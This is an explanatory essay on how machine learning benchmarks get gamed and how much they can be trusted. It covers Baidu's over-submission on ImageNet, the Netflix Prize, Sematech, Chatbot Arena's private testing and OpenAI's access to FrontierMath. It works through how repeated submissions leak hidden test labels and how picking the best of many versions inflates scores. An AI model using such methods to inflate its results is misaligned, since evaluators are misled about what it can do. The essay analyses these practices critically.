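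The contest rules limited the advantage of private data. Before 2014, teams could train only on the images provided. From then on, entries that used outside data competed separately. No similar rule covered computing power. AlexNet needed two graphics cards, whereas the settings in the 2017 winners' slides on the ImageNet website imply 32 or 64. The chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing time to entrants in 2014, and again with IBM in 2015. This helped smaller teams and also suited NVIDIA, whose chips the winning method needed.

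### Baidu's extra submissions

In early 2015 companies competed to report an error rate below the human rate of 5.1%. Microsoft announced 4.94% on 6 February, Google 4.8% five days later, and the Chinese search company Baidu 4.58% on 11 May, according to AIwire (2015).

Three days after Baidu's announcement, the organisers noticed something odd in their test server's records. In a June 2015 statement on the ImageNet website, they said that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions since late November. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48. In one five-day period in March the team made more than 40.

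The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months, because its later systems might build on what it had learned from the test. Ren Wu, who signed the team's apology, called the excess submissions a mistake but argued that the limit applied to each person, which would have allowed a team of five about 260 submissions. The blogger dswalter replied in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* that such a rule would favour large teams, and that no other team seemed to have read the limit that way. According to the journalist Stephen Chen, Baidu later said it had dismissed a team leader, whom it did not name, for telling junior engineers to exceed the limit.

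The organisers had no funding to withdraw, but they could refuse to recognise a score, which mattered to a company that had entered largely for recognition. However, their checks were weak. Anyone could open several accounts, and the organisers took more than five months to notice that the company had done so.

### How a score gives away hidden labels

A small example shows why the limit mattered. Suppose a hidden test has four photographs, each of a cat or a dog. A team answers "cat" every time and scores 50%, so two of the photographs must show dogs. It then changes answers one at a time:

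| Submission | Answers | Score | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, cat, cat, cat | 50% | Two photographs show dogs |
| 2 | dog, cat, cat, cat | 75% | The first is a dog |
| 3 | dog, dog, cat, cat | 50% | The second is a cat |
| 4 | dog, cat, dog, cat | 100% | The third is a dog and the fourth a cat |

After four submissions the team has a perfect score, although its software has not examined a single photograph.

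Two hundred submissions could not reveal 100,000 labels in this way, but the organisers named two subtler advantages. A team can keep the luckiest of many similar versions, and it can use the scores to decide which ideas to pursue, so its research gradually adapts to the test.

The first advantage was probably small because the test set was large. At an error rate near 4.6%, chance typically moves a score on 100,000 photographs by about 0.07 percentage points. If Baidu had submitted 200 equally good systems that made unrelated mistakes, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it was. Versions of the same system share most of their mistakes, so the effect of luck was probably smaller. But Baidu led Google by only 0.22 points, so even a small advantage could matter, and nobody can say how much the second advantage added.

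### New photographs, nearly the same ranking

Baidu broke the rules, but thousands of researchers who followed them had also spent years adjusting their systems to the same ImageNet images. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues tested whether this had made the scores meaningless. As *Datasets* describes, they built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and then ran many existing models on the new images.

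Every model did worse on the new photographs, by an amount equal to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new photographs to the old ones, but they concluded that slight remaining differences, rather than overfitting, caused the drop. Models that did better on the old test nearly always did better on the new one. Suppose an old model scores 70% on the original test and a newer one scores 80%. If the newer model had gained its lead by adapting to the original images, most of that lead should vanish on new ones, leaving scores of, say, 58% and 60%. The actual pattern was more like 58% and 69%.

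An error rate on ImageNet is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate on other photographs, even quite similar ones. The ranking is more useful, because a company could rely on it to choose the better of two network designs and then train that design on its own data.

### Hardt on why rankings survived

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) tries to explain why this worked. Textbooks advise researchers to set test data aside and use it only once, but researchers evaluated models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times. Hardt accepts many criticisms of benchmarks, including that they reward gaming and favour large companies, but argues that their rankings have been surprisingly reliable. Besides Recht's new photographs, the evidence includes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size.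 When researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on ImageNot from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

One possible reason is that researchers usually publish only when they clearly beat the record. Avrim Blum and Hardt turned this habit into a scoring rule called the Ladder. Suppose the record is 5.0% error and a new one must be at least 0.1 points better. A submission with 4.95% error gets back only the old record, while one with 4.8% sets a new record. Most submissions therefore reveal little about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt proved that such a leaderboard measures its best entry accurately even after many attempts. Publication habits only roughly resemble this rule, so the proof cannot fully explain what happened with ImageNet.

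The shared training set also made the comparison fair, because when every team trains on the same images, a higher score is good evidence of a better method. Today, developers train general models on different huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually do not know what is in them. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student may outscore a stronger one by having prepared for the questions. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Outside testers can do this only if the developer lets them train the model.

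General models also perform many tasks, so benchmarks have to combine many scores into one ranking. Hardt draws on the theory of voting to show that such rankings can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average position on three tasks, and model A beats model B on two of them. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join, finishing last on the two tasks A won but between B and A on the third. A's average position becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

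Models also become harder to evaluate when they are better than the people who grade them. Developers can use one model to judge another, but Hardt warns that these judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this using a sample of human grades. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction reduces the human grading needed by at most half.

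## What early disclosure does to effort: a contest experiment, the Netflix Prize and Sematech

ImageNet kept attracting teams even though its winners explained their methods, but there was no comparable contest in which winners kept their methods secret. Economists expect disclosure to help rivals build on good methods but weaken the incentive to find them.

Suppose five teams would each find a different improvement worth 10 points. If they keep their work secret, the best system gains 10 points. If they share it and two teams give up because of free-riding, the other three can combine their improvements and gain 30. In this example, sharing does worse only if all five teams give up, or if it discourages a team from pursuing an unusual idea worth more than the rest combined.

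### A programming contest with and without secrecy

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this trade-off on 733 members of TopCoder, which runs programming contests. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that identifies the gene segments a genetic sequence came from. Each submission had to process 100,000 sequences, and TopCoder's computers scored it for accuracy and speed. Contestants could improve a program step by step and see the effect of each change.

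Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by their results in past contests, took them three at a time from the top, and randomly sent one of each three to each group. This gave them three groups of similar skill, which worked on the problem for two weeks under different rules:

- In the secret group, contestants saw each other's scores but not each other's code.
- In the open group, everyone could read the full code of every submission as soon as it came in.
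- The mixed group kept its code secret in the first week and opened it in the second.

Each group had $1,000 in prize money a week. In the secret group, all of it went to the five best programs, with $500 for first place. In the open group, the five best programs earned half as much, and the other $500 went to the people whose code the winners said they had used.

| | Secret group | Mixed group | Open group |
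|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness reduced effort, though the open group still produced the best program. Entrants in the open group reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the secret group. About 60% of entrants answered that question, and if their answers were typical, the open group worked about half as many hours in total as the secret group.

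The open group's gains came from reusing code. Thirty of its 33 entrants read other people's code, looking at an average of 34 submissions each. Their scores tended to rise together because one person's improvement soon appeared in other people's programs. In the secret group, scores rose and fell with no common pattern, and contestants spent a lot of time on approaches that never did well. The gains went mainly to the strongest entrants. The top tenth scored at least 94 in the open group and at least 47 in the secret group, while the median hardly differed.

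Openness also narrowed the search. Three experts sorted the submissions by which of ten basic techniques they combined, and the open group had tried 30% fewer combinations. All of its submissions used combinations from the more promising half of those tried in the experiment. A narrower search saves work if somebody has already found the best approach, but a group that settles early may never discover a better one. In its summary of the study, the Innovation Growth Lab therefore recommends early disclosure for problems that already have a workable solution, and later disclosure for those that don't.

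The fall in hours is better evidence of lower effort than the gap in entry, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as 46 to 33 about one time in nine. Submissions may have dropped partly because contestants learned from other people's tests instead of running their own, or held back code they did not want to reveal. The open group's smaller top prizes may also have discouraged people, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of visible code. Boudreau and Lakhani ran each set of rules only once. They warn that openness may not produce the better result elsewhere, and they put more weight on the trade-off itself.

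### How far the result applies to AI labs

The experiment shows that effort can fall without reducing progress. If AI labs began publishing more and spending less on research, the lower spending alone would not prove that the field had slowed.

The effect is unlikely to be the same size among AI developers. First place earned at most $500 a week, and a contestant who lost interest could stop. A frontier lab has staff, data centres and investors, so it cannot drop out as easily, but it also loses far more if a rival copies its best method and takes its customers. These differences work in opposite directions, and the experiment does not show which is stronger. Copying was also unusually easy in the contest, since one click gave a contestant a working program. A lab that reads a rival's paper still has to rebuild the method and pay for its own training run, which gives the inventor some time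 to profit.

The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which was too short to show whether disclosure discourages work on methods that take years to become competitive, as neural networks did. It is most relevant to narrow engineering problems that can be scored automatically and have several known solutions, such as making training software run faster.

### The Netflix Prize

The Netflix Prize had a larger reward and lasted nearly three years, but it had no comparison group. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, released more than 100 million ratings that about 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. It asked contestants to predict another 2.8 million ratings it had withheld.

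Netflix (2006) explained the scoring in the contest rules. The measure was the root mean squared error (RMSE), which shows how far predictions typically are from the real ratings:

RMSE = √(sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² / number of ratings)

Suppose a system predicts 3.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 3.5 stars for four films, and the customer gives them 4, 5, 3 and 2. The first three predictions are each off by 0.5 and the last by 1.5. The squared errors average 0.75, and the RMSE is the square root of that, 0.87. Squaring makes the largest error count nine times as much as each of the others.

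Netflix's own system, Cinematch, had an RMSE of 0.9525. The first team to reduce this by 10%, to 0.8572, would start a final 30-day round, and the best entry at the end would win $1 million.

Netflix defended better than ImageNet against teams that learned from their scores. It randomly split the withheld ratings into two sets and did not reveal which ratings were in each. The leaderboard showed scores on one set, but only scores on the other counted towards the prizes, so a team gained nothing from a lucky public score. Netflix also limited how often each team could submit. This limit was easier to get round because people could belong to several teams. A blogger pointed out in *Netflix* (2007) that BellKor and KorBell held the top two places on the leaderboard, and assumed that one team was using two names to submit more often.

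Netflix also offered a $50,000 progress prize each year if the best team beat the previous winning score by at least 1%. To collect it, the winners had to license their method to Netflix and let the company publish a description detailed enough for other specialists to reproduce the results. They did not have to show rivals their source code, and they could keep competing for the $1 million. Rivals could therefore count on seeing the leading method once a year, whereas Boudreau and Lakhani's open group saw every new program immediately.

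Progress was fast at first. Forty teams beat Cinematch within three weeks, according to Manning's textbook *Ensemble methods*. In 2007 a team from AT&T Labs won the first progress prize with an 8.43% improvement, after more than 2,000 hours of work. The remaining 1.57 percentage points took almost two more years.

People rate films inconsistently, which limits how well any system can predict their ratings. Amatriain notes in *Big & Personal*, a 2013 account of Netflix's recommendation system, that the target was fairly close to this limit. This is a simpler explanation than the idea that publishing the winning method had discouraged everyone else.

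Contestants also had reasons to take part even if rivals copied their methods. Engineering & Science's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010) describes the data as a bigger attraction than the money, because researchers rarely had so much to work with. During the contest, one contestant, Simon Funk, used a blog to publish a fast way of applying matrix factorisation, which became one of the contest's most successful methods. Matrix factorisation gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers, which are calculated from past ratings and combined to predict new ones.

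### Why rival teams merged

The best entries blended many methods, because different methods make different mistakes. If a customer gives a film 4 stars and two methods predict 3.2 and 4.6, the average of the two predictions, 3.9, is closer than either one.

This made rivals valuable to each other. Suppose two teams each have a 30% chance of winning alone but a 70% chance together. If they merge and split the $1 million prize equally, each team's expected winnings rise from $300,000 to $350,000. A merger also lets a team trade its methods for a share of the prize instead of giving them away, so sharing does less damage to the incentive to work.

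In June 2009 two of the leading teams merged and became the first to pass the 10% mark, as Techdirt's *Did Someone Finally Win The Netflix Prize?* (2009) reported. That started the final 30 days. The merged team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, tied with The Ensemble, another group of former rivals. It won because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*. The winning team's seven members did not all meet in person until Netflix announced the award. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, said that given the hours people had worked, the company was "getting Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour".

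### How much of the winning system Netflix used

Netflix got most of its practical benefit from the contest's first year. The 2007 winners blended 107 methods, but Amatriain reports that the best two produced most of the improvement. Matrix factorisation had an RMSE of 0.8914 on its own, and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine had 0.8990. Together they reached about 0.88, an improvement of roughly 7.5%, so the other 105 methods added only about one percentage point. Netflix adapted the two methods to handle more than 5 billion ratings and was still using them in 2013.

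The system that won the $1 million Netflix Prize blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the system's new methods and decided the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

Netflix's business had also changed. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, explain that DVD customers chose films days before watching them, and Netflix got no feedback while they watched. After it launched streaming in 2007, people wanted something to watch immediately, and the company could see whether they finished it. Predicting star ratings became a small part of making good recommendations but remained the contest's target. In the last two years of the contest, contestants were still working hard to improve a score that mattered less and less to Netflix.

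### What Sematech's members shared and kept private

Contests provide little evidence of how companies adjust their research budgets when they share results. Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, provides some. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed it in 1987, when Japanese chipmakers were taking their market share. The US Department of Defense paid almost half of Sematech's annual budget of roughly $200 million.

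According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), each Sematech member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also supplied about 220 of Sematech's 400 technical staff, lending each person for 6 to 30 months. Several executives told government auditors that Sematech's technology spread most easily through personal contact.

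Sematech's members shared research on how to make chips. The consortium also tested and improved manufacturing equipment, helped develop standards for connecting machines, and drew up common plans for future technology. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of Sematech's research money went to projects it expected to produce usable results within one to three years.

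Flamm and Wang explain in *SEMATECH Revisited* that members paid for common projects while competing through internal research, which they tried to keep secret from each other. Sematech did not design chips, and its by-laws barred it from selling them, so a company could share a better way to operate a machine and still profit from its own chip designs. Most of the 575 research joint ventures that American firms formed between 1985 and 1994 also focused on production processes, according to *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology.

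Sematech at first tried to stop outsiders from free-riding. Equipment makers that developed a product with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of its other knowledge for two years. After strong criticism, Sematech suspended the sales ban in 1991, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months early.

Small companies also objected to the fees. A firm with $50 million in sales would have paid 2% of its sales, while one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had moved from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers.

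### Did members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow compared research and development (R&D) spending at 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993, including six Sematech members. They allowed for each firm's age and usual level of spending, and for changes that affected the whole industry. They estimated that membership reduced a firm's R&D spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. A reduction of 1.4 points would have been about $300 million in 1991, or 9% of the R&D spending in their sample.

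Members' spending still rose, from an average of 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while other firms' spending rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The estimate implies that members would have spent even more without Sematech.

Irwin and Klenow think members spent less on research because they no longer duplicated each other's work. Suppose 14 companies with $1 billion each in sales each pay Sematech $10 million, and the government matches their contributions. Sematech then has $280 million to spend. If every dollar saves each company 10 cents of its own research spending, each saves $28 million. After paying its $10 million fee, each company spends $18 million less in total, or 1.8% of its sales, and learns just as much as before.

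But a fall in spending can also mean that companies are trying less hard. Suppose two firms each spend $10 million testing the same machine and $10 million on a project of their own:

| | Testing the machine, both firms | Own projects, both firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| They run one test together | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
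| They invest less because rivals will copy them | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |

The total falls by $10 million in both the second and third rows. In the second row, the firms lose nothing because they only stop doing the same test twice, while in the third they do half as much original research. Researchers cannot distinguish between the two cases from spending figures alone, so they also need to know what the firms produced.

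Irwin and Klenow also looked at productivity, but it varied too much for them to detect any effect. Members' profits rose compared with those of other firms, which fits their explanation, but firms that cut useful research could also become more profitable for a while. Irwin and Klenow surveyed all 14 past and present members, and five replied. Three said that Sematech had not changed their total R&D spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient. These replies are slight evidence that Sematech reduced duplication. Its design also supports this explanation, since members kept the rewards of their internal research and so still had a reason to do it.

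The estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found errors in Irwin and Klenow's reported results. One published figure, a reduction of about 1 percentage point, should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. After Flamm and Wang corrected these problems and extended the data to 1998, the estimates still varied a lot with the firms and years included. They concluded that members probably did spend somewhat less, but that this is little evidence of why.

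They also point out that sharing can increase research. Suppose a company must spend $30 million on preliminary work before it can start a $20 million project that would bring in $45 million. It would lose $5 million by doing both alone, so it does neither. If it splits the preliminary work with a rival, its total cost falls to $35 million and the project becomes worthwhile.

After government funding ended in 1996, the companies that remained contributed more than members had before. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence that a substantial share of them found Sematech worth the money.

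## Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath: unequal access to a shared test

Sematech's members got new equipment before other firms, but everyone in the industry knew the terms. Some AI developers also had better access than others to two of the best-known tests of recent models, but most outsiders learned of this only later. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, a few companies tested many unreleased models and published only their best results. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and could read most of the solutions.

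### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023, and a company called Arena now runs it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, calling it a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only afterward, so a famous brand can't influence the vote.

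Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a strength, π, which it estimates from all the votes together:

chance that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose A wins three out of four votes against B, and B wins two out of three against C. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so A is six times as strong as C. The formula gives A a 6/7 chance (86%) of beating C, even if no visitor has compared them.

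Arena converts these strengths into points on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. In the example, A is 191 points ahead of B and 311 ahead of C. The gaps between leading models are usually much smaller, and a model 20 points ahead wins only about 53% of votes. Small gaps still matter to developers. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that these scores had come to influence billions of dollars of investment.

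### Choosing the best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models unusually rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under invented names and publish only the best score. It identified 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from an academic lab. Arena allowed these extra attempts, whereas Baidu had broken ImageNet's rules to get them.

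On Arena, each score contains some luck because it rests on a limited number of votes. The standard deviation measures how large that luck typically is. If the luck follows a bell curve, the chance that all 27 scores fall below a given level is the chance for one score raised to the power of 27:

| Level | Chance that one score is below it | Chance that all 27 are below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above the true score | 84% | 1% |
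| 2 standard deviations above | 97.7% | 54% |
| 3 standard deviations above | 99.9% | 96% |

When 27 identical models are tested, the best score nearly always lies between one and three standard deviations above their true score, and on average it is 2.0 above. Scores in the study had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. The best of the 27 would therefore look about 20 points better than it was, on average.

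Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site itself, entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta tested its 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. It advertised a score of 1,417 for Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, which put Maverick second on the leaderboard. But the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it released to the public. When Arena added the public version a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

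Meta had described the high-scoring version as experimental, but many readers took the score as a measure of the model they could download. Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and promised to update its policies. Most of the 30-place difference probably came from tuning the model to give answers voters liked, and luck alone would hardly explain a gap that large.

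### Visitors' questions as training data

Every time Arena shows a company's model to a visitor, the company can collect the visitor's question and train its next model on similar ones. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of all comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

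To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same length of time, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They then compared each copy's answers to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

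| Share of training data from Arena | ArenaHard answers preferred to Llama's | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data more than doubled the model's success on Arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge, which is consistent with overfitting. But another AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, and it may have favored a style that human voters would care less about. General knowledge is also only one of the things people want from a chatbot, so some of the gain may have been a real improvement at answering their questions.

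New questions arrive on Chatbot Arena every day, which should make it harder to prepare for, but some questions repeat. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again, word for word, in January.

Singh and colleagues also criticised the way Arena retired models. It had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking because visitors' questions change over time. For example, the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a rating based mostly on questions in other languages. In a simulation of four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order of the others.

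### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But the policy mainly helps developers who know about it and can afford to build many versions, and Singh and colleagues suspected that academic labs did not know about it.

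The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer testing 20 versions and found a gain of about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. Arena objected that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This estimate is plausible if luck is the only advantage, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points.

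Arena added that this advantage fades as new votes come in. If a version gained 20 points from luck in its first 1,000 votes, only about 10 of those points would remain after another 1,000 votes with average luck. The advantage of picking a version that voters really do prefer would remain, but Arena considers this a proper use of the benchmark because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will choose models that suit Arena's visitors and are no better for anyone else. Llama 4 supports their concern, because Meta didn't release the version that voters liked best.

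Arena argued that ArenaHard, which uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, could not show what would happen on the live site. It also disputed a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The published paper gives a similar total, 38.6%, because it counts open-weight models as well as fully open-source ones, so little disagreement remains on that point.

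Arena announced three changes in its reply:

- It would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release.
- It would mark the models it had retired.
- If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

The last rule deals directly with luck. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores. Arena adopted neither in its reply, and said it had always published results only for models the public could use.

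### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of original problems for it, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. Leading models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported.

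That same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. In January a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the connection. Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It could read all the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

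Many of the mathematicians had not known this. They had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not even to email the problems, so they had reason to assume that no AI company would see them. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch, but it acknowledged that it had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and could have told them all.

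Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post and said that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work". He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had supported the idea of a held-out set. OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's score was genuine, but said that Epoch was still building the held-out set and could not vouch for the result until it had run its own test.

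One of the contributing mathematicians pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems was hard to verify. Such a promise also left OpenAI another way to benefit. A lab that has the questions and solutions can test small experimental models on them every day and keep the methods that raise the score, so it learns much more than a rival that has to send each finished model to Epoch.

### Did OpenAI's access raise its scores?

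The held-out problems allow a partial check on whether OpenAI's models learned particular answers. Models that had learned them should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for a model OpenAI released in early 2026. FrontierMath has four difficulty tiers.

| | Problems with solutions available to OpenAI | Held-out problems |
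|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

The model did better on the available problems than on the held-out ones in the easier tiers and worse in Tier 4, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, also showed no sign of having learned the answers. It solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

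The samples are small, so chance could easily hide an advantage of 10 percentage points in Tiers 1–3. The comparison also can't detect the benefit of daily testing. If OpenAI chose better training methods by testing models on the problems it had, its models would improve on the held-out problems too. The scores would then accurately reflect the models' ability, but OpenAI would have had a research tool that its rivals lacked.

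Any such advantage did not keep rivals behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87.8% on Tier 4, ahead of the 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From 13% to 98% in about a year

Epoch designed Tier 4 to last, using short research projects by professors and postdoctoral researchers, and thought AI might not solve some of them for decades. The table shows how quickly scores rose. The 48% score comes from *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents built to help mathematicians.

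| System | Date | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Late 2025 | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | 38% | Original |
| AI co-mathematician | May 2026 | 48% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The final score means that GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, so the test is saturated.

Some of the jump after May came from corrections to the test. That month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the full benchmark by correcting 135 problems and removing 12. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the older scores probably understated what models could do. In October 2025,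 Epoch AI had estimated that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach of the models of the time, assuming an error rate of 10%, which it considered cautious. Keeping a test private protects the answers, but it also means few outsiders can find its mistakes.

Epoch's newer tests use questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced one on 1 September, with 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each attempt has a budget of $300 and 72 hours. No sponsor can see the answers in advance because none are known, and the company that made the model has no role in the marking.

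GPT-6 Astra solved two of this test's 68 problems (3%) when Adamczewski and Bloom first reported results in *FrontierMath Erdős*. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI. Later models may learn published solutions in training, so Epoch records the date of each solution and compares it with models' training cutoff dates.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

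Test designers can also make a test last longer by scoring it more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The Google researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

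Their main measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right if it answers each question in a group four times. For a single question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. If a model gets five of the six right, there are 5 ways to choose four correct answers and 15 ways to choose any four, so it scores 5/15, or 33%. On the usual measure it would score 83%. The group's score is the product of the four variants' scores.

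| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

On a single try, the top three models are within 1 percentage point of each other, but on the stricter score they spread over 6.6 points. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, so its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image.

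The questions were easy but not trivial for people, who got 91% right when they tried one from each group. Because nobody asked them the same question repeatedly, there is no human figure to compare with the stricter score.

Google has even more control over this test than OpenAI had over FrontierMath. It wrote the questions, keeps 432 of them private, uses one of its own models to mark the answers, and ranks its models against its rivals'. Kelly and colleagues had an Anthropic model check the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct. OpenAI's models also hold the top two places, so the results show no obvious sign that Google favoured itself.

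The way the researchers chose the questions may even have helped OpenAI. They kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models had got wrong. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the test probably contains more questions that exposed weaknesses in Google's and Anthropic's models. If newer models share those weaknesses, OpenAI's models would have an advantage. Google's access could matter more in future if its engineers use the private questions while developing new models.

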